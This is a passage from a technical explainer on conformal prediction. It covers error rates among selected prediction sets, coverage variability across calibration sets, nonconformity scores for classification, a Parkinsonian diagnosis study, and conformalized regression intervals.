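The fewer single-label sets there are, the higher their error rate can be. Empty sets reduce how high it can be, because each one counts as one of the permitted errors. This is why the species average does so well in the table. Its 49 empty sets account for more than half of its 82 errors, and the other 33 errors occurred among 474 single-label sets.

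The formula also lets a user estimate this error rate before learning any true labels. Suppose 1,000 predictions at α = 0.05 include 400 single-label sets and 10 empty ones. About 50 sets should be wrong, including the 10 empty ones, which leaves about 40 errors among the 400 single-label sets, or 10%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues propose plotting this estimate for many values of α and choosing a level from the plot. The estimate is noisy when α is large, because there are then many empty sets and few single-label ones. There may also be no level that suits the user. On one chemical data set, a nearest-neighbour predictor did not give single-label sets for more than about 40% of cases at any level.

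### Reporting only the informative sets

The same problem affects any rule that keeps sets because they are small or otherwise useful. A hospital might act only on sets that contain just "healthy" or just "sick" and send everyone else for more tests. The guarantee covers all the patients together. Sets that contain both labels are always correct, so dropping them raises the error rate among the rest.

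Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, present a method that controls the error rate among the reported sets directly. FCR stands for false coverage rate, the expected share of reported sets that miss the truth. (The share counts as zero if the method reports nothing.)

The user first lists the sets that count as informative, such as all those with one or two labels. Each set C also gets a weight w(C), for instance one divided by its size. Write q(C) for the probability that the model assigns to the labels in C taken together. For each case, the method finds the informative set with the highest value of

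w(C) q(C) + μ (q(C) − (1 − α)),

and reports it only if this value is above zero. The number μ sets how cautious the method is. When μ is zero, small sets do well. As μ rises, sets whose estimated probability is below 1 − α lose value.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the model gives three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The method reports the top label alone when μ is below 1/3 and the top two labels when μ is between 1/3 and 4. It reports nothing when μ is 4 or higher, because even the top two labels together have a probability of only 0.8. If the probabilities were 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, the top two would reach 0.95, so the method would report a set however high μ was.

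The model's probabilities may be wrong, so the method uses calibration data to choose μ. It applies each value of μ to the n calibration cases and the m new ones, and estimates the error rate among reported sets as

((1 + number of wrong reported calibration sets) / (n + 1)) ÷ (number of reported new sets / m).

The method then uses the smallest μ for which the estimate is at most α. With 1,000 calibration cases and 500 new ones, 39 wrong calibration sets and 250 reported new sets give an estimate of 4% divided by 50%, or 8%, which is low enough for α = 0.1. If no value of μ meets this condition, the method reports no sets.

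Solomon and colleagues prove that the false coverage rate is then at most α for any number of calibration cases. The proof assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. It also assumes that raising μ never removes labels from a case's set, which holds for common choices such as a limit on the number of labels.

In simulations with ten classes and α = 0.05, ordinary conformal sets had a false coverage rate above 5% in many settings once the user kept only the informative ones. The new method kept the rate at or just below 5%. It also gave more useful sets than two earlier corrections, one of which rebuilds the selected sets at a stricter significance level. In a test on photographs at α = 0.1, however, the rate for uncorrected conformal sets happened to stay below 10% even after selection.

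A variant of the method handles cases that arrive one at a time by choosing μ from the calibration data alone. Its error rates in the experiments were almost the same, but its proven guarantee for small samples is much weaker. That guarantee bounds the probability that the next case's set is both reported and wrong. Ordinary conformal sets already satisfy this bound, because this probability can't exceed the probability that the set is wrong.

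### Errors over a run of predictions

In online use, the user of full conformal prediction learns each true answer before making the next prediction and adds it to the data. Errors on successive predictions are then independent, even though the predictions rely on almost the same data. If each prediction has a 5% chance of error, about 5% of a long run will therefore be wrong. Without independence, the errors might cluster, so that a user has either none or a great many.

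To see why, we can consider the first 20 examples without regard to their order. Under exchangeability, each of them is equally likely to have come twentieth, so the chance of an error at step 20 is the same whatever the 20 examples are. Later predictions depend on these examples but not on their order, so knowing whether those predictions were right doesn't change the chance that the twentieth was. Fisher's interval has the same property, but according to Shafer and Vovk nobody noticed until the work on conformal prediction.

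Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the errors are independent when the scores have no ties. At step t, the p-value of the true answer is then equally likely to be 1/t, 2/t and so on up to 1, so the probability of an error can be lower than α. With α = 0.05, no error is possible in the first 19 steps, and at step 39 the probability is 1/39, or 2.6%.

Random tie-breaking raises the probability of error to exactly α at every step, even when scores are tied. The errors then behave like tosses of a biased coin, so in 1,000 predictions at α = 0.05 the user can expect 50 errors, with a standard deviation of about 7. Without random tie-breaking, the p-values are at least as large, so the predictor makes no more errors and its long-run error rate is at most α. Gammerman and Vovk ran a nearest-neighbour predictor without random tie-breaking on 9,298 handwritten digits in random order. At 97.5%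 confidence it made about 250 errors, a rate close to the intended 2.5%.

Gammerman and Vovk use a mail-sorting centre to illustrate a practical difficulty with online use. If a person supplies the correct postcode for every letter straight after the prediction, the centre doesn't need the program. They therefore also consider cases where the person supplies postcodes late or for only some letters, and show that a weaker form of validity still holds.

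### Coverage for one fixed calibration set

Most users of split conformal prediction calibrate only once, so all their predictions use a threshold from the same calibration set. If the scores in that set happen to be low, the threshold is too low and every later prediction set is more likely to miss the true outcome. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that coverage varies from one calibration set to another but is fixed after calibration.

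For independent draws and scores without ties, the distribution of this coverage is known exactly. Give each calibration score a number between 0 and 1, the share of all possible cases that score lower. These n numbers behave like random draws in which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before, so coverage is the k-th smallest of the n random numbers. It follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. The mean is the average coverage from the last section, k / (n + 1), and the variance is

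k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, k is 901 and coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution. Its mean is 90.01% and its standard deviation is about 0.95 percentage points, so coverage usually lies between 88% and 92%. About 48% of calibration sets give less than 90%, and about 2% give less than 88%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider this spread good enough for most purposes and recommend about 1,000 calibration examples.

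Coverage is much more likely to fall far below the target when the calibration set is small. In the example with nine patients and α = 0.2, coverage follows a Beta(8, 2) distribution. Its mean is 80%, but about 7% of such calibration sets give coverage below 60%. The spread shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many calibration examples.

Testing the finished predictor adds more random variation. If a user calibrates for 90% coverage on 1,000 cases and then checks the sets on another 1,000, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. A result of 88% is therefore no sign of a mistake in the program.

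*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions whether a guarantee that averages over calibration sets is relevant to a clinic. The objection is reasonable because a hospital typically has one calibration set, and the better ones it might have drawn don't help its patients. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) measures the risk of a bad calibration set by the lower tail of the beta distribution, which gives the probability of drawing one.

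The user can reduce the risk that a particular calibration set gives coverage below the target by raising the threshold. With 1,000 calibration scores, using about the 916th smallest instead of the 901st gives at least 90% coverage for 95% of calibration sets. Average coverage rises to about 91.5%, and the prediction sets become slightly larger. This works only for split conformal prediction. According to *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), full conformal prediction can't give such a guarantee because its sets can depend too heavily on individual examples.

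## Sets of labels in classification

Two conformal classifiers with the same neural network, calibration set and α can give very different prediction sets if they use different nonconformity scores. The coverage guarantee holds for any score, but the choice of score determines how large the sets are, which inputs get the large ones, and which labels rarely appear.

### One minus the softmax score

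The simplest score, used for the nine patients earlier, is

s(x, y) = 1 − f(x, y),

where f(x, y) is the softmax score that the network gives label y for input x. If q is the k-th smallest calibration score, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before, the set contains every label whose softmax score is at least 1 − q. For the nine patients at α = 0.2, q was 0.62, so a disease needed a softmax score of at least 0.38. The cutoff is the same for every input, however the rest of the probability is spread over the other labels. Mauricio Sadinle, Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, who published a study of this rule in 2019, called the results "least ambiguous" sets, with ambiguity meaning the average number of labels.

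### Adaptive prediction sets

If the softmax scores were the true probabilities, one could build a 90% set for each input by ranking the labels from most to least probable and adding them until their total probability reached 0.9. Softmax scores are usually not that accurate, so adaptive prediction sets (APS) take the stopping point from the calibration data. A label's score in APS is the sum of its own softmax score and those of all the labels ranked above it.

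For each calibration case, the user goes down the ranked list as far as the true label and records the running total. The k-th smallest of these totals is the threshold. For a new input, the set contains the labels whose running total is no higher than the threshold.

The two rules behave differently on an easy input and a hard one, each with four possible labels.

| Rank of label | Easy input: softmax score | Running total | Hard input: softmax score | Running total |
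|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The easy input gets one label with either a softmax cutoff of 0.30 or a cumulative cutoff of 0.92. The hard input gets no labels with the softmax cutoff and three with the cumulative cutoff.

Suppose that the softmax scores are correct and that 95% of inputs are like the easy one. The softmax rule covers 90% of the easy inputs and none of the hard ones, so its overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, which is enough for α = 0.15. Its sets contain 0.95 labels on average. A user with a hard input gets an empty set, which signals a difficult case but never contains the true label. The cumulative rule covers 90% of the easy inputs and 78% of the hard ones. Its sets contain 1.1 labels on average, and the three-label set for a hard input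 leaves out only one label.

The cumulative rule can give an easy input an empty set. At a cutoff of 0.85, the easy input's first label alone exceeds the cutoff, so its set is empty, while the hard input still gets three labels. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid empty sets by also including the label that takes the total past the cutoff. In the example with a cutoff of 0.92, this gives two labels for the easy input and four for the hard one.

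Another remedy is to count only part of a label's own softmax score. In the original 2020 version of APS, Yaniv Romano, Matteo Sesia and Emmanuel Candès multiplied that score by a random number u between 0 and 1. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, points out that the calibration step guarantees coverage without this randomness, so u can be a constant. Setting u to zero causes ties, because every top-ranked label then scores zero. A small value such as 0.001 avoids ties and lets the top label of almost every input enter before any second-ranked label does.

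### The regularised version

With a thousand classes, the softmax scores far down the ranking are tiny and unreliable. A running total may need dozens of such labels to rise from 0.95 to 0.98, so adaptive sets can become very long. Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), which Angelopoulos, Bates and two colleagues introduced later in 2020, add a penalty for low-ranked labels:

s(x, y) = (softmax scores ranked above y) + u × f(x, y) + λ × max(0, r − r₀).

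Here the first term is a sum, r is the rank of label y, r₀ is the last rank without a penalty, and λ is the penalty for each rank after that. With u = 1, λ = 0.2 and r₀ = 1, the hard input's four labels score 0.28, 0.74, 1.18 and 1.60. A cutoff of 0.92 therefore includes two labels, compared with three without the penalty.

In practice the cutoff would also change, because the same penalty applies to the calibration cases. The method produces smaller sets if the true label usually ranks near the top, since few calibration cases then receive a large penalty. If λ is very large, the rank outweighs everything else and almost every set has the same size, so set size no longer indicates whether an input is easy or hard.

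A further variant from 2023, SAPS, uses only the highest softmax score, on the reasoning that the lower ones are mostly noise. It assigns the top label a score of u times that value, and a label of rank r ≥ 2 a score of the full value plus λ(r − 2 + u).

### Measures of set size

The usual measure of efficiency is the mean set size, which can hide important differences. For example, five empty sets and five two-label sets average one label, as do ten single-label sets. It therefore helps to also report the share of sets with exactly one label, which give the user a definite answer, and the share that are empty.

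Empty sets are common mainly when α is higher than the classifier's error rate. A classifier that is right 95% of the time could reach 95% coverage by always returning its top label. If the user asks for only 85% coverage, the method can make ten more errors in every hundred cases, and some of these can be empty sets. A smaller α removes most empty sets.

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend plotting how often each set size occurs. A wide spread of sizes is generally a good sign, provided that the large sets occur for the hard inputs. Mean set sizes from different papers are rarely comparable, because a more accurate network gives smaller sets with any reasonable score.

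### The score that gives the smallest sets

When the true distribution is known, the best score is 1 / p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the true probability of label y given input x. Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2026 that, for independent draws, this score with random tie-breaking gives the smallest mean set size among all methods with coverage of at least 1 − α for every exchangeable distribution. They assume that every label has a probability above zero. Their result holds for any number of past cases, whereas earlier versions mostly concerned the limit of infinite data. They credit two other recent papers with closely related results for finite samples.

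The proof treats set size as a property of a hypothesis test. With K possible labels, the mean set size is K times the probability that a label picked uniformly at random is in the set. Small sets therefore require a test that rejects random labels as often as possible while rejecting the true label with probability at most α. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), the best such test rejects the labels whose probability under random choice is highest relative to their probability of being the true label. These probabilities are 1/K and p(y | x), so their ratio is proportional to 1 / p(y | x).

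The four-label example shows the same thing with numbers. Suppose that easy and hard inputs are equally common and the softmax scores are correct. Both rules can give one label to the easy input and three to the hard one, which covers 84% of cases with two labels on average. To raise coverage, the softmax rule next adds the hard input's fourth label, which has probability 0.22, while the cumulative rule adds the easy input's second label, which has probability 0.06. The sets then average 2.5 labels under both rules, but coverage is 95% under the softmax rule and only 87% under the cumulative rule.

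Only the order of the scores matters, so 1 / p(y | x) and 1 − p(y | x) give identical sets. One minus the softmax score is therefore equivalent to the optimal score, with the network's estimate replacing the true probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the mean size of its sets approaches the minimum as the estimated probabilities approach the true ones. Under similar conditions, the cumulative score's sets approach the smallest ones that meet the same minimum coverage for nearly every input. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that minimizing mean set size often conflicts with achieving this coverage for each input.

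When a network's probabilities are inaccurate, the theorem does not establish which score is best, so the choice has to be made by experiment. The softmax rule compares scores across inputs, so it performs worse if the network is overconfident on some inputs and not on others. Adjusting the probabilities, for example by temperature scaling, can change the sets even if it preserves each input's ranking of the labels.

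### Comparisons on images

According to Boman, RAPS produced much smaller sets than APS in the RAPS paper, and SAPS produced slightly smaller sets than RAPS in the SAPS paper. Boman's May 2026 benchmark compares these scores with several others on the same networks. It uses ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, which have small pictures in 100 and 10 classes.

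Boman averages the mean set size over 50 values of α instead of fixing one. The values run from 0.001 up to the network's error rate, so the target coverage runs from 99.9% down to the network's accuracy. The main network, a ResNet-50, has an error rate of about 0.24 on ImageNet, 0.15 on CIFAR-100 and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. Boman does not report the observed coverage, reasoning that any departure from 1 − α would come from chance or a programming error. Calibration used 40,000 images for ImageNet and 10,000 for each of the other datasets, and testing used 10,000 for each dataset. The table gives the median results over 100 random splits.

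| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS, random u | 20.85 | 18.21 | 1.58 |
| APS, u = 0.001 | 15.49 | 6.71 | 1.19 |
| RAPS, u = 0.001 | 9.92 | 4.92 | 1.35 |
| SAPS, u = 0.001 | 9.60 | 4.75 | 1.26 |
| Distance to the label | 8.46 | 5.57 | 1.14 |
| Distance to the class average | 8.53 | 2.78 | 1.08 |
| Fast gradient | 7.64 | 4.25 | 1.12 |

The last three scores measure distances. The first compares the softmax scores with a perfect prediction, which gives 1 to the candidate label and 0 to the rest. The second compares the network's output, or an internal layer, with its average over calibration cases of the candidate class. The third, the fast gradient score, estimates how far the network's last internal layer would have to move to produce a perfect prediction. The figures for the first two scores come from whichever version of each did best on each data set.

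Replacing the random u with a small constant helped APS on all three data sets and made its sets almost two thirds smaller on CIFAR-100. The penalty in RAPS helped when there were many classes but hurt on CIFAR-10, where the network was 97% accurate. Boman used the same penalty, λ = 0.2, throughout, so tuning it might improve RAPS and SAPS.

The best score also depends on the type of network. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, the distance to the class average gave 6.88 labels and APS gave 25.8. How distance is measured can matter even more. The distance to the label in the table is based on angle. With straight-line distance, the ImageNet figure rises from 8.46 to 137.7.

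Boman's benchmark omits plain one minus softmax, the theoretically optimal score, so it doesn't test how well that score does with an estimated model. The averages also give weight to very small values of α, where sets are large. A user who needs 90% coverage should compare scores at α = 0.1 on their own data.

### Many rare classes

ImageNet and the CIFAR collections have roughly equal numbers of pictures in each class, but collections of plant photographs typically have thousands of pictures of a common species and only a few of a rare one. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) studies Pl@ntNet-300K, which has 1,081 plant species, and iNaturalist-2018, which has 8,142 species of many kinds.

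On Pl@ntNet at α = 0.1, using one minus softmax as the score gave sets averaging only 1.57 labels, but 421 species were left out of the set at least half the time when they were the correct label. Such failures barely affect marginal coverage because it weights each species by how common it is, and rare species are often the ones botanists most want to find. If a species accounts for one photograph in 100,000, missing it every time lowers marginal coverage by 0.001 percentage points.

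Ding and colleagues therefore also measure macro-coverage, the plain average of the coverage of each class. They prove that, for a given mean set size, macro-coverage is highest when the set contains the labels with the largest values of

p(y | x) / p(y),

where p(y) is the share of all cases that have label y. This ratio shows how much the photograph has raised the probability of the species. Suppose a common species makes up 2% of photographs and the network gives it a probability of 60%, while a rare one makes up 0.01% and gets 1%. The ratios are 30 and 100, so the rare species enters first.

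The method uses the network's estimates of these probabilities and takes the negative of the ratio as the nonconformity score. The calibration step is unchanged, so the usual marginal guarantee still applies. On Pl@ntNet, the sets grew to 2.57 labels on average, and the number of species with coverage of 50% or less fell from 421 to 180. Separate thresholds for each species reduced that number to zero, but the sets then averaged 780 labels because many species had too few calibration photographs to be excluded from any set. The species counts are rough, since 69% of the species have fewer than ten test photographs.

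Users can also give some classes extra weight. In one test, multiplying the ratios of 33 at-risk plant species by a larger weight raised their coverage. The sets grew only slightly, and the coverage of other species did not noticeably change. The ratio score still does not guarantee any particular level of macro-coverage, a problem that *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) addresses.

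### A study of Parkinsonian diagnosis

Rare classes cause problems even when there are only three labels. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (Bi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used data on 3,434 people from a Canadian research network. Of these, 2,853 had Parkinson's disease, 171 were in an atypical group with related disorders or other neurological conditions, and 410 were healthy controls. The main analysis had 833 possible inputs, and the median participant lacked 75.6% of them.

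The study used one minus the estimated probability as its score, with a separate cutoff for each diagnosis. The target coverage was 95% for the atypical group and 90% for the other two. In an invented example from the study, the model gives Parkinson's disease a probability of 0.60, the atypical group 0.30 and the healthy group 0.10, so the scores are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. With cutoffs of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.75, the set contains Parkinson's disease and the atypical group, whose scores are below their cutoffs. If no label meets its cutoff, a fallback rule adds one, so no set is empty.

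Bi and colleagues compared six rules:

- **Single answer:** report the most probable diagnosis according to the main model, a blend of two classifiers.
- **Main model's set:** apply the cutoffs to the same probabilities.
- **Union:** build a set for each of 21 analyses, which use different models and assumptions about the missing data, and include every label that appears in any of them.
- **Combined score:** for each label, take a high value among its 21 scores (the weighted 90th percentile) and calibrate new cutoffs.
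- **Reliability check:** start from the combined-score sets and enlarge the single-label ones that seem unreliable.
- **Cost-based enlargement:** add further labels when the estimated harm of omitting them outweighs a penalty for larger sets.

Cross-validation, repeated three times, tested every participant once per repeat, which gave 10,302 test records. The study reports these results for the whole cohort:

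| Rule | Overall coverage | Parkinson's / atypical / healthy | Mean labels | Sets with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 89.3% | 98.6% / 10.3% / 57.2% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Main model's set | 93.4% | 93.1% / 98.1% / 93.3% | 1.85 | 13.8% |
| Union | about 99% | 98.7% / 100% / withheld | 2.29 | 31.7% |
| Combined score | 90.1% | 89.9% / 96.7% / 88.9% | 1.81 | 9.1% |
| Cost-based enlargement | 98.8% | 100% / 97.3% / 90.7% | 2.04 | 22.0% |

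(The study withheld one figure to protect participants' privacy. The table leaves out the reliability check. On the fifth of records on which the 21 analyses disagreed most, this check added few labels to the combined-score sets, which rose from 1.78 to 1.82 on average.)

The single answer was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 83.1% for always answering "Parkinson's disease". The single answer found only about one in ten of the atypical cases. Using the same underlying probabilities, the main model's sets included the atypical label for 98% of these cases, but they contained 0.85 extra labels per record on average.

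High coverage of a class is less impressive if its label is in nearly every set. The union covered every atypical case, but 97.5% of all its sets contained the atypical label. Every set from the cost-based rule contained Parkinson's disease, so the rule covered 100% of that group but could not rule the disease out for anyone. Bi and colleagues therefore report how often each label appears as well as how often it is correct.

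Single-label sets made up about 3% of records under the union and 28% with the combined score. Errors were unevenly distributed among these sets. Of the 298 combined-score sets that contained only the atypical label, 180 were wrong, even though coverage of the atypical group was above its target. Coverage is the share of people with an atypical disorder whose set includes that label, but a doctor who sees the set {atypical} needs to know what share of people with that set have such a disorder. Because the atypical group makes up only 5% of participants, even a small error rate among everyone else can produce more wrong {atypical} sets than correct ones.

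Records with more missing information got larger sets. The union returned all three diagnoses for 96.5% of the 2,516 test records with the greatest information deficit, which weights missing inputs by their importance to one of the models. The median share of inputs missing was 92.4% for healthy controls and 72.1% for people with Parkinson's disease, so some of the classifier's success may reflect how the data were collected.

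## Intervals in regression

In regression, every number is a candidate answer, so full conformal prediction can't test them all. Even a grid from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.0001 would take about 10,000 model fits for one new case. Regression methods instead compute which numbers would pass the p-value test.

### From a score to an interval

In the split version this takes one line of algebra. The simplest nonconformity score is the absolute residual,

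s(x, y) = |y − f(x)|,

the distance between a candidate y and the model's prediction f(x). As in classification, the threshold q is the k-th smallest calibration score. A number stays in the set if its distance from f(x) is at most q, so the set is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q. If a model estimates a child's bone age at 9.5 years and q is 1.2, the interval runs from 8.3 to 10.7 years.

In the full version, linear regression has the exact shortcut described earlier. For other models, one can search for the two ends of the interval instead of testing a grid of values. Wu, Leisen and Rubio (2025), in *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes*, do this for outcomes between 0 and 1. They find one number that passes the test and then repeatedly halve the gap between it and a number that fails. Locating an end to within 0.0001 takes about 14 fits. The search relies on the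 accepted numbers forming a single interval, and Wu and colleagues found no exceptions in their simulations or their data.

### Predicting a petal's width

Shafer and Vovk's regression example uses the same 25 irises as their classification example. The task is to predict the petal width of the 25th plant from its sepal length of 6.8. The true width is 1.4.

Shafer and Vovk's first score is the absolute error of a nearest-neighbour prediction. A plant's predicted petal width is that of the plant with the closest sepal length, or the median if several are equally close. The two plants closest to the new one both have a sepal length of 6.7, and their petal widths are 1.4 and 1.7, so the prediction is 1.55 and a candidate y scores |y − 1.55|. The new plant is not the nearest neighbour of any other plant, so the other 24 scores don't depend on y. Shafer and Vovk give the two largest of these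 as 0.75 and 0.40.

At 96% confidence, a candidate's p-value must exceed 0.04, or 1/25. At least one other plant must therefore score as high as the candidate, which means that |y − 1.55| is at most 0.75. The interval is [0.8, 2.3]. At 92% confidence, at least two other plants must score as high, so the distance can be at most 0.40. Since the data record widths to one decimal place, this gives [1.2, 1.9]. (The printed data actually give a largest score of 0.70, which would narrow the 96% interval to [0.9, 2.2].)

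The second score is the distance from a least-squares line fitted to all 25 plants, including the new one with its candidate width y. The line changes with y, so every plant's score depends on y and has the form |cy + d|. For the new plant it is |0.805y − 1.345|. For the 15th plant it is |0.003y + 0.551|, which is at least as high as the new plant's score when y lies between 0.98 and 2.36. Each of the 24 old plants gives such an interval. A candidate belongs to the 96% set if it lies in at least one of these intervals and to the 92% set if it lies in at least two.

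The textbook method for the same problem fits a line to the 24 old plants and assumes that errors around the line are normally distributed. The line predicts 1.66.

| Confidence level | Conformal, nearest neighbour | Conformal, least squares | Textbook, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | [0.8, 2.3] | [1.0, 2.4] | [1.0, 2.3] |
| 92% | [1.2, 1.9] | [1.0, 2.3] | [1.1, 2.2] |

All six intervals contain 1.4. With least squares, dropping the assumption of normal errors widens the interval by only 0.1 or 0.2. The assumption matters more at higher confidence levels. The textbook formula gives a 99% interval of about [0.8, 2.5], but the conformal set is the whole number line at any confidence level above 96%, because a conformal p-value from 25 plants cannot be lower than 0.04.

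### Intervals that widen for harder cases

With absolute residuals in the split version, every interval has the same width, 2q. This works poorly when some cases are harder to predict than others. For example, *A practical artificial intelligence framework for legal age estimation* (2026), which estimates age from collarbone scans, found much smaller errors between 17 and 25 than at younger and older ages. A constant width would be needlessly wide for people in that range and too narrow for many outside it.

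One remedy is to divide the residual by an estimate of how difficult the case is:

s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / σ(x).

The interval is then f(x) ± qσ(x). If q is 2, a case with σ = 0.5 gets a margin of 1 on each side, and a case with σ = 3 gets a margin of 6. The coverage proof still applies as long as σ, like f, comes from the training data alone. Usually σ is a second model trained to predict the size of f's errors. People often add a small constant to σ so that a value near zero doesn't produce an enormous score.

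Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, describe two weaknesses of this approach. If all cases are equally hard, estimating σ only adds noise, which widens the intervals. The other weakness is overfitting. A large network may have almost no error on its training examples, so the second model has little to learn from, and its estimates are a poor guide to which new cases are hard.

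Training the prediction and σ together is a way around this. Messoudi, Rousseau and Destercke (2026), in *SPACR*, use a network with two outputs and minimise the average of

|y − f(x)| + σ(x) + λ × max(|y − f(x)| − σ(x), 0).

The first term rewards accuracy, the second keeps σ small, and the third penalises answers that lie outside f(x) ± σ(x). In their experiments λ is 5. Raising σ by a small amount then adds that amount to the loss for every case and subtracts five times as much for each case outside the band, so the loss is lowest when about one case in five is outside. This puts σ near the 80th percentile of the errors for similar inputs. The calibration set then supplies the q for any confidence level, without retraining. Messoudi and colleagues report narrower intervals than with ordinary residual scores on both tabular data and images.

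### Conformalized quantile regression

Quantile regression estimates the ends of an interval directly. For a 90% interval, one output of the model estimates the 5% quantile, the number that the answer falls below 5% of the time for inputs like this one, and another estimates the 95% quantile. The model is trained with a lopsided penalty called the pinball loss. For the 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 for an output that is too low by 1 and 0.05 for one that is too high by 1, so the average penalty is smallest when the answer exceeds the output about 5% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that almost any model can be adapted to quantile regression just by changing the loss function.

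The estimated quantiles can be wrong, so the range has no guaranteed coverage. Romano and colleagues supply the guarantee by calibrating it. If the model's range is from lo(x) to hi(x), their score is

s(x, y) = max(lo(x) − y, y − hi(x)).

This score is the distance from y to the range if y lies outside it, and minus the distance to the nearer end if y lies inside. With a predicted range of 20 to 30, an answer of 32 scores 2 and an answer of 24 scores −4. The threshold q is again the k-th smallest calibration score, and the final interval runs from lo(x) − q to hi(x) + q.

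If q is 1.5, the range of 20 to 30 becomes 18.5 to 31.5. If q is −1, it becomes 21 to 29. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (2022) notes that the threshold q can be negative, which happens when the original ranges cover more of the calibration cases than necessary. The correction is the same for every input, so a threshold of −1 would turn a range of 24 to 25 into an empty set.

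The guarantee limits the total error rate, so all the errors could be on one side of the interval. Someone who worries mainly about answers above the interval can calibrate the two ends separately, each at α/2. In Romano and colleagues' experiments with neural networks, this increased the average interval width from 1.40 to 1.58.

Those experiments covered 11 data sets at 90% confidence. The table shows average interval widths after dividing each data set's answers by their mean absolute value.

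| Score | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute residual | 2.16 | 2.24 |
| Residual divided by estimated difficulty | 1.81 | 1.82 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.40 | 1.41 |

Average coverage was between 89.9% and 90.4% in all six cases. Without calibration, the neural network's quantile ranges covered 88.5% and the random forest's 92.6%.

The ranking can reverse when data are scarce. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) includes a yacht data set with only 308 cases. At 90% confidence, the average interval width was 4.09 for conformalized quantile regression and 2.55 for ordinary split conformal prediction, and both covered about 90%. At 99%, the widths were 18.65 and 10.02. A likely reason is that only about 15 of the 308 cases lie below a 5% quantile, which leaves very little data for estimating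 it. The paper's own method approximates full conformal prediction, so it needs no separate calibration set. It reduced the 90% width to 1.59, but its coverage was 87.4%.

### Outcomes with fixed limits

Proportions must lie between 0 and 1, but a constant-width interval around a prediction of 0.03 might run from −0.05 to 0.11. Cutting off the part below 0 doesn't reduce coverage. However, the interval is still based on a symmetric margin, even though when a prediction is near 0, the plausible values lie mostly above it.

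Wu and colleagues avoid this with a model that estimates a whole distribution for each case. Their preferred score starts from F(y), the model's probability that the outcome is at most y. It converts F(y) into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve and ignores the sign. A threshold of 2 keeps every y between the model's 2.3% and 97.7% points. These points are always between 0 and 1, and they are further apart on the side where the distribution has its longer tail. If the model is overconfident, the calibration scores are larger, so the threshold rises and the intervals widen.

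In simulations at 90% confidence with 50 cases, split intervals covered about 92.5% and full intervals about 90.4%. Rounding explains most of the gap. An even split leaves 25 calibration cases, so k is 24 and the expected coverage is 24/26, or 92.3%. The full version uses all 50 cases, which gives 46/51, or 90.2%. The split intervals were also wider, by about a third in one setting (0.64 against 0.49). With 1,000 cases, the difference in that setting was below 1%.

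Wu and colleagues also predicted the body fat of 183 young women from eight body measurements. The full version with their preferred score gave intervals about 13 percentage points wide, compared with about 16 for the widest of the other full-version models. Each model covered 19 of the 20 test cases, or 95%. With so few cases, one more miss would have reduced a model's coverage to 90%.

### When one interval is a poor summary

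An interval includes everything between its ends. Suppose the answer for some input is equally likely to be close to 2 or close to 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each value. The average is 6, which almost never occurs. A 90% interval built from absolute residuals around 6 runs from about 1.4 to 10.6, and so does the range between the true 5% and 95% quantiles. Most values in this interval are practically impossible.

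A set made of two pieces, from 1.2 to 2.8 and from 9.2 to 10.8, has the same coverage and about a third of the total length. Conformal prediction produces such sets if the score depends on how probable each value is. One such score is one divided by the estimated probability density. This form is optimal when the density is known. But the user has to estimate the density for every input, which takes more data than estimating an average or two quantiles.

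### Conformal predictive distributions

Sometimes the user wants to know whether the true value exceeds a limit. In an example from the age-estimation study, a person has an estimated age of 20.5 and an 80% interval that starts at 18.41, so the procedure classifies the person as an adult. This is an indirect way to answer the question, because the user has to pick a confidence level first and the 20% error rate covers mistakes at both ends of the interval.

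A conformal predictive distribution answers it more directly. Romano and colleagues describe it as an extension of conformal prediction that estimates a probability distribution instead of an interval. It needs a score that keeps the sign of the error, such as the prediction minus the candidate, f(x) − y. A very low candidate has a very high score, so its p-value is close to 0. As y increases, its score falls, more calibration scores are at least as high, and the p-value climbs towards 1. Plotted against y, the p-values therefore form a rising curve from 0 to 1, which is what a distribution function looks like. (Absolute residuals wouldn't work here, because their p-values rise up to the prediction and then fall again.)

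Suppose that nine calibration cases had true ages that differed from the estimates by −2.4, −1.6, −0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 1.7 and 2.6 years. Adding these errors to 20.5 gives nine possible ages:

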